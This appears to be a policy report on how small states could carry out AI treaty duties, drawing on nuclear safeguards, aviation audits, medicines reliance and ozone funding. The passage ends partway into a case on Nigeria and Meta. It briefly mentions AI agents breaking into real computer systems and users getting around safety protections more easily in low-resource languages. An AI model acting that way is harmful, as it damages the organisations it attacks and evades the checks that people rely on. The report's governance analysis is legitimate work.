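An official has to find out what nuclear material is in the country. In a small state, that usually means asking the hospitals, the customs office and any company that X-rays pipes or welds. Some equipment for cancer treatment and industrial imaging is shielded with depleted uranium, and its owner may not know that the uranium counts as nuclear material. The official sends a list of the items to the IAEA and reports later imports and exports. Under the Additional Protocol, the official also files a declaration every year, much of which may be "nothing to declare".

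If inspectors come, the official arranges their visas, meets them and takes them to the hospital. The country also needs a law that requires the hospital to answer questions and allow access.

Safeguards work in small states is too little for a full-time post. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2016) notes that the people responsible often handle radiation safety and security as well, and suggests ways to combine the tasks. The guide includes the necessary forms and instructions. Officials can send their reports through a secure website, which 127 states were using by mid-2025.

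The main weakness of such an office is that it may depend on one person. If that person retires without a successor, the IAEA's letters may go unanswered for months, although nobody in the country has done anything wrong. The IAEA's website keeps a record of past correspondence, so a new official can at least see what their predecessor sent.

### Advisory missions and COMPASS

States that want more help can ask the IAEA for an advisory mission, in which experts review the national authority and recommend improvements. Bolivia and Cameroon each had one in the year to June 2025. Both were taking part in COMPASS, a programme the IAEA launched in 2020 to give states longer and more tailored help.

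COMPASS began with a pilot that ended in 2023 and covered Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. A regular cycle followed in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. In the year to June 2025, these four states received 20 activities between them, including two reviews of their safeguards regulations, two national training courses and a practice inspection. Eighteen partners supported the work, among them Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Commission. The IAEA had completed the cycle by November 2026.

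Practice inspections seem especially useful for a small authority, which might otherwise meet its first inspector during a real dispute. An AI regulator could practise by counting the chips in a university's data centre with a visiting expert.

The IAEA's published results are mostly counts of the help it gave. More than 358 experts from 147 states took its courses in the year to June 2025, an average of between two and three per state. These figures do not show whether the participants' accounts became more accurate or whether the participants kept their jobs. As with the visiting tax auditors, comparing a country's reports from before the programme with those from several years later would give better evidence of whether their quality improved.

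COMPASS also takes only four countries per cycle, so it would need more than fifty years to cover every state with a small quantities protocol. Most of these states don't need the programme, because they have only hospital equipment to list, and that does not justify involving 18 foreign partners. The programme makes more sense for a country like Bangladesh, which has been building its first nuclear power plant.

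### Saudi Arabia outgrows the exemption

The IAEA's board approved a small quantities protocol for Saudi Arabia in June 2005, three months before it revised the standard text. Saudi Arabia therefore got the original version, which came into force in 2009.

Saudi Arabia began building a small research reactor in Riyadh in late 2018. Under its original small quantities protocol, the government had to tell the IAEA only six months before nuclear material arrived at the reactor, and inspectors had no right to inspect it until then. The revised protocol would have ended this exemption at the planning stage. Saudi Arabia announced in 2023 that it would give up its protocol and had done so by the end of 2024, about six years after construction began.

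The old text allowed Saudi Arabia to wait. Money was hardly the obstacle, since the country could afford as many specialists as it needed, and it had also taken part in the COMPASS pilot.

Saudi Arabia now has an ordinary safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, and it wants a much larger nuclear industry. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that could eventually let it enrich uranium. At the end of November, the US Senate had yet to vote on a motion to reject the deal, but AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecasts that it will come into force in December.

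US nuclear agreements usually come with the Additional Protocol, but the United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated separate inspection terms instead. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Grossi, the IAEA chief, called the terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*).

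In a November 2026 brief urging senators to reject the US-Saudi nuclear deal, the Arms Control Association objects that it strengthens monitoring only where Americans and Saudis work together. Inspectors could not insist on visiting an undeclared site, a uranium mine or a workshop that develops enrichment machines without using uranium. They also could not take samples across a wide area to look for traces of secret work.

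*The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew, 2026) is more favourable. In Nephew's account, the deal bars Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium above 5% unless the United States agrees after a separate study, and it gives Washington something close to a veto over Saudi nuclear projects. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) puts the enrichment ceiling at 20%. Both figures may be right if 20% is the most the United States could approve.

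Inspection at two hours' notice is a strong protection against cheating at a known plant, because nobody could rebuild an enrichment line in that time, but it is useless against an undeclared plant. Nephew also accepts that the risk of Saudi cheating remains. The American veto reduces this risk as long as Saudi Arabia depends on American technology, but an agreement with one supplier can do little about a secret site that uses non-American technology.

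By the time a country outgrows an exemption, it may have large contracts to offer, which would give its supplier a reason to accept weaker checks than the international standard. The same could happen with AI chips, which Gulf states are also buying in large numbers. A treaty should therefore specify which duties apply once a state passes the exemption limit, before a sale depends on the answer.

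### Does a clean record show that safeguards work?

As far as anyone knows, no state with a small quantities protocol has used it to hide a weapons programme. The best-known offenders, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, had larger nuclear programmes and no such exemption.

This is weak evidence that the checks would catch a cheat. Suppose that 100 exempt states each have a 1% chance of cheating over some period, whatever the inspectors do. If inspectors detect 90% of cheats, the chance that they find none is

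(1 − 0.01 × 0.9)^100 ≈ 40%

If inspectors detect only 10% of cheats, the chance that they find none is about 90%, so a clean record is more than twice as likely under bad inspectors as under good ones. This calculation leaves out deterrence. Good inspectors may also persuade states not to cheat, but a clean record can't show how often that happens.

Physical barriers probably explain most of the safeguards record in small states. A state without a reactor or an enrichment plant would need years, a lot of money and foreign equipment to make a bomb. Few small states have wanted one, and export controls hinder those that might. Safeguards paperwork adds a little protection by making a false statement a clear breach of a treaty.

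A better test would use the inventories that states had to submit when they adopted the revised protocol. Nobody could check their holdings under the old protocol, so these inventories show what the exemption had hidden. If dozens of states reported only hospital shields and laboratory samples, and inspectors confirmed those reports, the IAEA was right to trust them.

The safeguards record is good evidence that poor and very small states can do safeguards work. Nearly a hundred governments, many with few or no nuclear specialists, have kept meeting a treaty duty that takes a few days or weeks a year. The IAEA's worst failures of access have been outside this group. In 2025 it could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which the European Union blamed on Iran's persistent lack of cooperation.

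### Belfield's IAEA for AI

Academics, companies and political leaders first proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023, mostly without much detail. Belfield (2024) gives more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The proposed International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, help members benefit from the technology. It would grow in stages. National institutes would compare their tests, governments would agree on standards at summits, and the agency would then compare what companies publish with what they promised. Inspections would come last and only at the largest clusters, where inspectors might open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring.

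A second agreement would give states a reason to join. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield thinks governments that regulate their own developers would not tolerate a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven.

The controls would rely on a few suppliers. Belfield notes that the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. A registry of advanced chips could start with reports from NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

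This design requires less of weak states than a rival proposal by the Oxford researcher Robert Trager and others, under which an international body would certify whole jurisdictions, much as aviation auditors do. Belfield's agency would look mainly at companies and their data centres, so it would have almost nothing to inspect in a country with no large data centre. Certification could require that same country to have a working regulator, even if it had nothing to regulate.

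Belfield answers three criticisms of the nuclear comparison. One is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already share many security concerns, and that testing will settle some of their remaining disagreements. Evidence of the danger has grown, with AI agents breaking into real computer systems in 2026. But the American government still rejects global control, so more evidence may not be enough to bring agreement.

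Other critics object that AI is software and can't be physically locked away. Belfield answers that training needs scarce chips and enormous amounts of electricity, both of which inspectors can measure. This is a good answer for training but a poor one for finished models, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from its owner's stock. An agency that monitors computing clusters would therefore do little for a country mainly worried about a model that criminals have already downloaded.

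Belfield cites assessments that the IAEA has been remarkably successful, and its record in small states, at least, gives no reason to disagree with them. These assessments contradict the remaining criticism, that the IAEA itself failed.

Belfield accepts some drawbacks. Chip controls encourage smuggling, could worsen relations with China, and would divide the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but had no effective rules for frontier AI at the time, might resent the limits. Belfield also says the case for the controls would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train with far less computation or across many small sites.

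Belfield's proposal relies on the United States to lead its allies, probably without China. This reliance is the greatest practical difficulty in late 2026, and one Belfield did not expect. Without American support, an agency could still collect declarations from Kenya or Norway, but it would have no control over most of the chips.

### A light tier for states without large clusters

An AI treaty could copy the small quantities protocol. A state would declare that nobody on its territory has a cluster above a set size, keep a short list of smaller ones and admit inspectors on request. In return, it would not need the permanent team that a host of large clusters needs. Several facts make this arrangement reasonable for uranium, and not all of them hold for chips:

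| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time to pass the limit | Usually years | Weeks, if a building with power is ready |
| Traces of past use | Particles that last for years | Logs that an operator can delete |
| Civilian demand in a small state | Hospitals and a few laboratories | Banks, universities, government offices and many others |
| Use from abroad | The material has to cross a border | Anyone can rent chips over the internet |
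| Validity of the limit | Set by physics | Falls as chips and methods improve |

Under the IAEA's categories, almost every route to a large cluster would count as near term and deserve frequent checks. A yearly declaration is too slow, because a company could install its servers in February, finish a 90-day training run in May and sell them before the next declaration fell due. The duty to notify should therefore begin when a company orders the chips or applies for the power, just as the duty under the 2005 protocol begins with the decision to build a reactor. Suppliers should also report deliveries, so that the agency doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty.

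An inspector who wipes a cloth across a wall can find particles from uranium enrichment that took place years earlier. Training a model leaves no comparable trace in the room. An operator can also stop a training run in seconds, but can't easily remove thousands of chips in two hours, so a short-notice inspection can still establish whether the chips are there. The light tier should be limited to that check.

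**Civilian uses.** The nuclear limits apply to everything in the country, so a state can't keep its exemption by dividing its uranium among ten warehouses. Under the same rule for chips, innocent states would soon lose their exemption. If negotiators copied the margin for plutonium, they would set the limit at an eighth of the capacity needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is about 4,000 H100s, or only 230 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips at 8-bit precision. A few banks and a university could together exceed that limit even if none of them could train a frontier model. A limit on the total capacity each company owns or rents would be more practical, although officials would then have to find out whether several companies have the same owner.

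The largest difference from the nuclear case is that companies can rent chips abroad. A company in an exempt state could train a model on chips in another country while its government truthfully declared that the state had no cluster. The country with the chips would have to report large foreign customers, and the exempt state would have to ask its own companies what they had rented and report the answers. The agency could then match the two reports, as the IAEA does with shipments of uranium. If the country with the chips had not joined the treaty, the agency would have only the exempt state's report.

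A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1974, but a limit of 4,000 H100s would be out of date within a few years. To avoid repeating the history of the 1974 text, the treaty should set the limit in operations per second and let a technical body adjust it without another ratification.

The light tier therefore gives small states a duty they can carry out, but it would not find a hidden cluster by itself. Most of the protection would have to come from chip makers and cloud providers, who can tell the agency when a state's declaration is wrong. A false declaration would justify an inspection or a halt to further deliveries, even if nobody could prove what the chips had computed.

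### What a treaty would have to ask of a small state

A state in the light tier would need only one named official and a deputy, each working on the treaty for perhaps a few weeks a year. They could be the same people who check the electricity company's customers and the import records, or they could work at the telecoms regulator. Without a deputy, the office would stop working whenever the official left.

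The state would need a short law requiring companies to report large clusters before the chips arrive, and large amounts of computing rented abroad. The law should also punish false answers and let international inspectors enter any data centre, declared or not. The agency could provide a template for the law, the forms, a secure website, satellite images and the inspectors, so the state would have to pay for little beyond part of two salaries.

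Each state should also send a full inventory when it joins, because the 1974 protocol left the IAEA unable to tell which states qualified for the exemption. A state that does not control all of its territory could still take part. It should mark the areas it cannot vouch for, and the agency could then monitor those areas by satellite and ask chip suppliers about deliveries to them.

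## The record of shared inspection and capacity-building in aviation, medicines and ozone protection

In aviation, foreign auditors examine a state's regulator, and other countries may ban the state's airlines if the regulator does badly. Nuclear safeguards inspectors check a state's uranium and leave the quality of its regulator mostly to voluntary advisory missions. They seldom have reason to notice if a small state files accurate declarations every year but cannot supervise a company.

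### Auditing the regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors check whether an authority has the laws, staff and procedures to inspect airlines and airports. They do not certify airlines.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, explains the scoring. Auditors work through a list of 790 questions and drop those that don't apply, such as questions about designing aircraft in a country that designs none. The score is

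satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 700 applicable questions and 483 satisfactory answers would score 69%. The latest world average, which ICAO published in July 2026, is also 69%. Audits raised the average from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% at the end of 2024.

The breakdown by task is more informative than the average:

| Score at the end of 2024 | World | Europe and North Atlantic | Eastern and Southern Africa | West and Central Africa |
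|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 78% | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| Qualified technical staff | 63% | 67% | 60% | 61% |
| Continuing inspections | 63% | 77% | 46% | 48% |
| Resolving safety problems | 57% | 70% | 38% | 36% |

West and Central Africa now scores almost as high as Europe on aviation law, but only about half as high on resolving safety problems. Over ten years, its score for technical staff rose from 35% to 61%, while its score for resolving problems rose only from 29% to 36%. The staff score partly reflects training programmes and training records, so a donor could raise it by paying for courses, but making an airline repair its aircraft also requires a regulator with the authority to ground them.

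ICAO's report gives no average for low-income countries, and its regional averages hide large differences. Nigeria's score rose from about 70% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to African Pilot (2026), though ICAO still had to validate the result (Oriental News, *Nigeria records improved aviation safety performance*). By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six of its members. Three are small island states (Dominica, Kiribati and Tuvalu), and three have had recent wars (Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen). Somalia has joined the nuclear safeguards system, but an aviation audit requires far more of a government than a safeguards declaration does.

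Scores can also fall. Among countries audited more than once, ICAO counted 50 cases in which scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 in which they fell, by an average of 15. An old audit result may therefore be a poor guide to the present regulator. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the official who runs the programme sees a need to consider time limits for old results. According to the same newsletter, ICAO identified 2,862 deficiencies and closed 985 in 20 audits and related activities in 2025. Seven other activities were postponed.

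### One inspectorate for several states

Suppose six islands each need five specialists, one each for pilot licensing, flight operations, aircraft maintenance, airports and air traffic control. If they hired separately, they would need 30 people, many without enough work to fill the week. A shared office might need only ten, who could also cover for one another.

The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority oversees aviation safety for six island states, including Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. East African, Central American and Pacific states have regional bodies that support their national regulators. ICAO allows states to delegate inspections and other tasks to such bodies, but each state remains responsible for safety. It also needs enough staff of its own to work with the regional body and act on its findings.

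A shared inspectorate can be as weak as a national one, and its mistakes affect every member. ICAO therefore offers to assess regional bodies too. In October 2024, it carried out the first assessment under its revised programme, reviewing the general organisation of the East African Community's agency and its work on aircraft maintenance. Assessment is voluntary and ICAO charges fees to cover the costs, so the poorest regional bodies may be the last to apply. ICAO plans to simplify the fees.

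A shared team of AI testers would have the same limit, because each member state would still need a law allowing it to use the team's evidence and an official who can impose a penalty. Without these, the team would produce more findings that go unresolved.

### What a bad audit costs

ICAO cannot ban an airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines generally cannot start new services to the United States, though they may keep existing ones under closer inspection. Larger and richer countries can also face these restrictions, as Mexico did from May 2021 to September 2023.

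The European Union publishes a list of airlines banned from its airspace. In June 2026 it included 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose aviation authorities the EU considered inadequate, according to The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026). In December 2024 it included 129 airlines, 100 of them from 15 such countries (AviTrader, 2024).

Kyrgyzstan was on the list from its first edition in 2006 until June 2026. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* reports that the Kyrgyz regulator suspended the operating certificates of five local airlines, leaving seven, to help end the ban. The African audit scores suggest that weak regulators find this kind of action hardest. The hope of flying to Europe probably gave officials an argument against airline owners who did not want oversight.

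Kyrgyzstan also had help after a 2016 audit. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore provided free courses. Even so, the EU ban lasted another decade.

The European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* says that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. That is plausible, but the Commission is assessing its own list, and the number of countries on it rose from 15 to 16 even though Kyrgyzstan left, so at least two others must have joined. A ban also has little effect on airlines that don't want to fly to Europe, and it punishes careful airlines along with careless ones.

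### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes copying this arrangement. An International AI Organization would agree minimum standards with national regulators, then certify countries that had put the standards into law and could enforce them. It would leave each government to license companies.

Certified countries would admit a product only if any AI used to develop it had been trained in a certified country. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries. A country might have to write these restrictions into its trade law to get certified. Penalties would then apply automatically, so no government would have to make the politically difficult decision to single out a neighbour.

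In one version of the standards, governments would license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would have to account for its chip purchases, protect the models it holds from theft, and report customers who train frontier models.

Trager and colleagues accept that smaller or less developed states could not build a regulator able to do all this, so the organisation would monitor companies for any state that asked. If a poor country hosted one data centre with 1,200 chips, for example, international staff would inspect it and the government would impose any penalty. The country could then earn its certificate without employing any chip engineers. This arrangement might also protect commercial secrets better than storing them on a ministry's computers.

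*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) makes a similar case for combining audits with help in meeting the standards. If future rules limit access to powerful AI in badly governed countries, that help would keep those countries from losing access simply because they are poor.

One problem with the proposal is that a customs officer can't tell which model wrote part of an accounting program, whereas an aircraft has a registration number on its tail. Trager and colleagues themselves expect that export controls would have to evolve to cope with software. Importers could sign declarations about the models they used, but few low-capacity states could check them.

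The great powers also have less in common on AI than on aviation. Trager and colleagues worry that some would use the organisation to learn about their rivals' best systems, and that if a few large markets left, others could follow. A more immediate difficulty in late 2026 is that the United States rejects global governance of AI. If it refused certification, members would have to ban products developed with American models, including those of their own software companies. A Kenyan firm that used an American chatbot to write its code could then lose its European customers. Members would almost certainly abandon the rule rather than enforce such a ban.

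Restricting market access therefore works best against the countries where AI safety least often requires it. The EU could do without Kyrgyz airlines, but few countries could do without the leading American models. Certification could still stop a small country from becoming a haven for developers who want to avoid the rules, particularly if chip exporters took part.

ICAO's scores also suggest that a certificate should depend heavily on results. A country that passed a model AI law and sent ten officials on a course could score well on half of an aviation-style audit. Trager and colleagues point to the international body that evaluates controls on money laundering, which assesses 11 practical outcomes as well as the law. An AI auditor could ask how many reports a ministry had received, how many it had questioned, and what happened to the last company that gave a false answer. A country with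 no developer or large data centre may have no cases to describe, so auditors would need another way to tell whether its ministry was paying attention. A practice case would be enough, such as sending the ministry an invented report with an obvious error to see whether anyone notices.

### Medicines and borrowed assessments

Countries use aviation audits to judge whether they can trust another country's regulator. Medicines regulators go further and use one another's work. The application for a new drug may run to tens of thousands of pages on chemistry, manufacturing and clinical trials, and a small country may have only a handful of people who can assess it.

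The World Health Organization (WHO) distinguishes reliance, in which a regulator still makes its own decision, from recognition, in which it accepts another regulator's decision as sufficient.

WHO runs a procedure for medicines that its own experts have already assessed, a status called prequalification. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer applies to the national regulator and allows WHO to share its confidential reports.
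2. The regulator agrees to keep them secret and receives the full assessment and the factory inspection findings.
3. It checks that the product is the same one WHO assessed, with the same formula, factory and specifications.
4. It considers local matters, such as whether the medicine will survive storage in a hot climate, and aims to decide within 90 days.
5. WHO and the manufacturer tell it about later changes or safety problems.

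The regulator still has to license importers, collect reports of side effects and remove bad batches, because a foreign assessment of a manufacturer or formula can't show what is in the products sold locally. In 2022, around 70 children in The Gambia died of kidney injury that investigators linked to contaminated syrups made in India. Indian officials disputed the link. The Gambia had no laboratory able to test the syrups, so it had to send samples abroad after children had fallen ill.

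WHO grades regulators on four maturity levels. At level 1, only some parts of a regulatory system exist. A level 2 system performs some of the essential functions, a level 3 system is stable and works well, and a level 4 system is advanced and continually improving. WHO has estimated that about 70% of countries are at level 1 or 2. By the end of 2024, eight of Africa's 54 countries had reached level 3 for medicines, vaccines or both. One of them was Rwanda, a low-income country, so a poor country can build a competent regulator, although poverty makes it harder.

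Reliance can save a lot of time. Singapore's regulator aims to complete a full evaluation of a new drug within 270 working days, but to verify one that trusted foreign regulators have already approved within 60. The United Kingdom, which has one of the world's most experienced regulators, also offers a 60-day route for some drugs approved elsewhere, compared with 150 days for its ordinary national assessment. These are targets, and the clock usually stops while a company answers questions, so patients may wait longer.

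Reliance can save even more time in an emergency. WHO listed two versions of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use on 15 February 2021, and Ghana received its first doses from the global vaccine-sharing scheme nine days later. No regulator could have reviewed the trials from scratch in that time. But reliance can't help when a company never applies for approval, which is a common problem in small markets.

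An AI office could follow most of the same steps. It would obtain a foreign institute's report, check that the model on sale is the version the institute tested, and add a test in a local language. Confirming the version is harder for a chatbot than for a pill, because a developer can change the chatbot's filters overnight without changing its name. The law should therefore require developers to notify the office of significant changes, and the office should rerun a small set of prompts after each one.

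The larger difference is the developer's motive. A drug company lets WHO share its confidential information because it can't legally sell the medicine until the national regulator approves it. In most countries an AI developer can start selling first and answer regulators' questions later. A small state could copy the medicines procedure only if it required something of the developer before sale, even if that was just permission for the state to receive an existing foreign report.

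### The Multilateral Fund and the ozone officers

A state gains little from assessments made by others if its ministry has nobody to read them. The Montreal Protocol addresses this problem by paying for a ministry official.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits countries to phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries got later deadlines, and since 1991 wealthier countries have paid into a Multilateral Fund that covers the agreed extra costs of compliance. The Fund pays factories to change equipment, trains technicians and customs officers, and supports national ozone units in more than 140 developing countries. In a small state, this unit may be one or two people in the environment ministry.

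Their main tool is the import licence. For each group of chemicals, the treaty defines

consumption = production + imports − exports

Most small countries make none of these chemicals, so they limit consumption by controlling imports. If a country may consume ten tonnes this year, its ozone officer divides that amount among the licensed importers, customs officers stop any shipment without a licence, and the ozone officer reports the total. Nobody has to visit thousands of refrigerator repair shops. As with uranium, officials can also check a shipment against the exporting country's records.

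Since 2022, the Fund has paid at least $60,000 a year for a country's ozone unit. At that minimum, units in 100 small states would cost $6 million a year. Donors agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $322 million a year, so the 100 units would take less than 2% of it. Most of the budget pays for changing what industry does.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been very good. Every UN member has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Developing countries, including very poor ones, ended almost all CFC consumption by their 2010 deadline. When a country misses a target, a committee usually asks for an explanation and a plan to return to compliance, and may arrange more help. If that fails, other members can restrict the country's trade in the chemicals.

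The Fund has also renewed grants for many ozone units for decades, whereas Tax Inspectors Without Borders often ends its help after a year or two. Long-term funding lets an official make a career of the job and a successor learn it before the official retires. Recipients have a say in the spending too, because the committee that runs the Fund has seven members from donor countries and seven from developing countries.

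### Was ozone simply an easy problem?

Sceptics attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to chemistry and market structure. Few companies made CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont and its competitors could sell substitutes, so they lost less from a ban. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Once the large producers stopped, a small country could hardly have kept buying CFCs, whether or not it had an ozone officer.

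This explanation probably accounts for most of the fall in CFC use. The Fund's contribution is difficult to measure because nearly every developing country that needed help received it, so there is no comparison group. But substitutes alone don't make people comply. Scientists measuring the air found that annual emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. They traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the substitute. This happened even though China had far more administrative capacity than most members. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown.

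AI chips, like CFCs, have few producers, so a small state could do much of its monitoring through import records and suppliers' reports. But unlike CFC producers, AI developers have no substitute that would let them give up large training runs without losing much. Air sampling at a station in Hawaii can also reveal illegal CFC production, and no similar method exists for illegal training runs. Paying a chip officer in every country would therefore achieve less than paying an ozone officer did.

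It would still be cheap. In many poor countries, $60,000 a year would cover the part-time official and deputy that a country without large clusters needs, plus travel and training. Doing this for 100 countries would cost less than a tenth of the UK AI Security Institute's yearly budget. The money should fund the post itself, because free training doesn't help if the official's job is cut in the next budget.

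### What AI capacity-building offers in late 2026

No AI fund of this kind exists yet. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building and returned to the subject at a special AI safety summit held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between the risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them. 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026) reports more than 250 attendees from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society.

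The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks, and proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Press accounts of the call mention no sum of money or binding duty.

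Guterres separately asked UN members to negotiate a risk management framework within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its proposed contents, including common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the measures. An equivalent of the ozone units would belong under that support. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the framework.

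A day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on capacity-building, much of which concerns the use of AI. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and all three options require data, computing power, skills and institutions. The panel thinks investment is scarcest in data, although data is the most reusable of the four.

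UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* also covers supervision. It reports that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. It recommends test sets written with native speakers, and lists the ability to evaluate and govern AI among a country's needs. A country that wrote such a test set for its health chatbot could also use much of it to check a foreign developer's claims.

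Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation on innovation, help developing countries share in the benefits, and coordinate rules and standards.

| Programme or proposal | Help with using or building AI | Help with supervising AI |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel's brief | Data, skills, adapting open models | Local test sets, institutions able to evaluate and govern |
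| Bridgetown summit | Regional chip pools, more investment | Stronger institutions for managing risks |
| Guterres's proposed framework | None listed | Common tests, independent evaluation, support for applying them |
| China's organisation | Shared technology and training | Coordination of rules and standards |

The table lists only subjects, and nobody has published a budget that divides the money between the columns. The most concrete items are on the left. A chip pool has a price and a minister can open it, while "stronger institutions" could mean a new inspectorate or a two-day workshop. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* carries the Finnish transport ministry's account of the summit, which also emphasizes sharing the benefits more evenly. That is understandable, since a poor country may gain more this year from a tool that helps nurses than from an AI inspector. But training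 people to write prompts or adapt models may not teach them to question a developer.

Donors could make some of the spending serve both purposes. They could reserve a twentieth of a regional pool's chip-hours for regulators to test open-weight models. Regulators could also practise supervision on the pool itself. On the assumptions used earlier, 1,000 H100 chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would need nearly ten months to reach the EU's threshold. The pool should therefore publish who used its chips and for how long. Officials who check that record would learn to read chip accounts before they receive any from a private company.

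### When borrowed judgement stops being a judgement

In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and many other countries. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept refusing approval. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and companies withdrew it in Europe in late 1961. If the United States had relied on the German decision, thousands more children might have been harmed.

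If every government relies on one assessor, that assessor's mistakes spread to all of them. Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If five governments rely on its report, there is a 20% chance that all five miss the fault. If a second, equally good team tests the model independently, the chance that both teams miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In practice two teams often use similar methods, so the gain is smaller. Low-capacity states can't afford five full evaluations, but a group of them could insist that at least two institutes test the most dangerous abilities.

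A safety assessment that is right for one country can also be wrong for another. In 1999, the manufacturer of the first rotavirus vaccine withdrew it in the United States after it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. Few American children died of rotavirus, so the withdrawal made sense there. The virus was then killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine would probably have prevented many more deaths than it caused. It never came into wide use in those countries, and new vaccines became available only in 2006. AI regulators will face the same kind of choice. A medical chatbot that is worse than an American doctor may be better than no doctor, and a safety institute in London has no particular right to decide for Malawi whether to use one.

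A government therefore needs to see the assessor's reasons and evidence, not just a pass or fail, and needs the power to reach a different decision. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants part of that power written into contracts. When asked at the summit whether the government should have a "kill switch" for a developer's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that the ability to stop should be "a condition of the sale". A kill switch would let Barbados act on a foreign warning without waiting for the developer's consent. It wouldn't stop an agent running on a computer abroad from attacking a Barbadian bank, and the government might hesitate to use it if hospitals and banks depended on the same model. Officials should test the switch on one service at a time and keep a fallback for each.

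In a video message to the summit, President Macron suggested another condition for access to markets, that companies agree to the principles of the Paris Call. A small state could adopt that rule in a day, but a signature doesn't show that a company follows the principles. The state would be relying on others for both the standard and the judgment that a company meets it.

A regulator that relies on foreign assessments for good reasons will sometimes disagree with them. An outside auditor could ask an AI office for the last foreign assessment it questioned, restricted or rejected. If the office has accepted 50 in a row without asking the assessors for anything, the assessments may all have been sound, but it is more likely that nobody at the office is reading them.

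## Cases of governments acting against technology companies and chip smuggling

An office that reads foreign assessments carefully still has to make companies act on them. Hardly any government has tried to make a frontier developer act on a model's dangers. The closest evidence comes from governments that have acted against large technology companies over privacy or sexual images, and against AI chip smugglers. Several of these governments are capable overall, so it is more useful to look at how well each could do the specific task.

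### Nigeria's two cases against Meta

In May 2021 Nigeria's competition regulator, the FCCPC, began investigating a new privacy policy for WhatsApp, which Meta owns. According to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), the regulator treated violations of data and consumer protection as a competition problem too, which brought the case within its powers. It rejected the remedies Meta offered in April 2024 and imposed a $220 million penalty that July.

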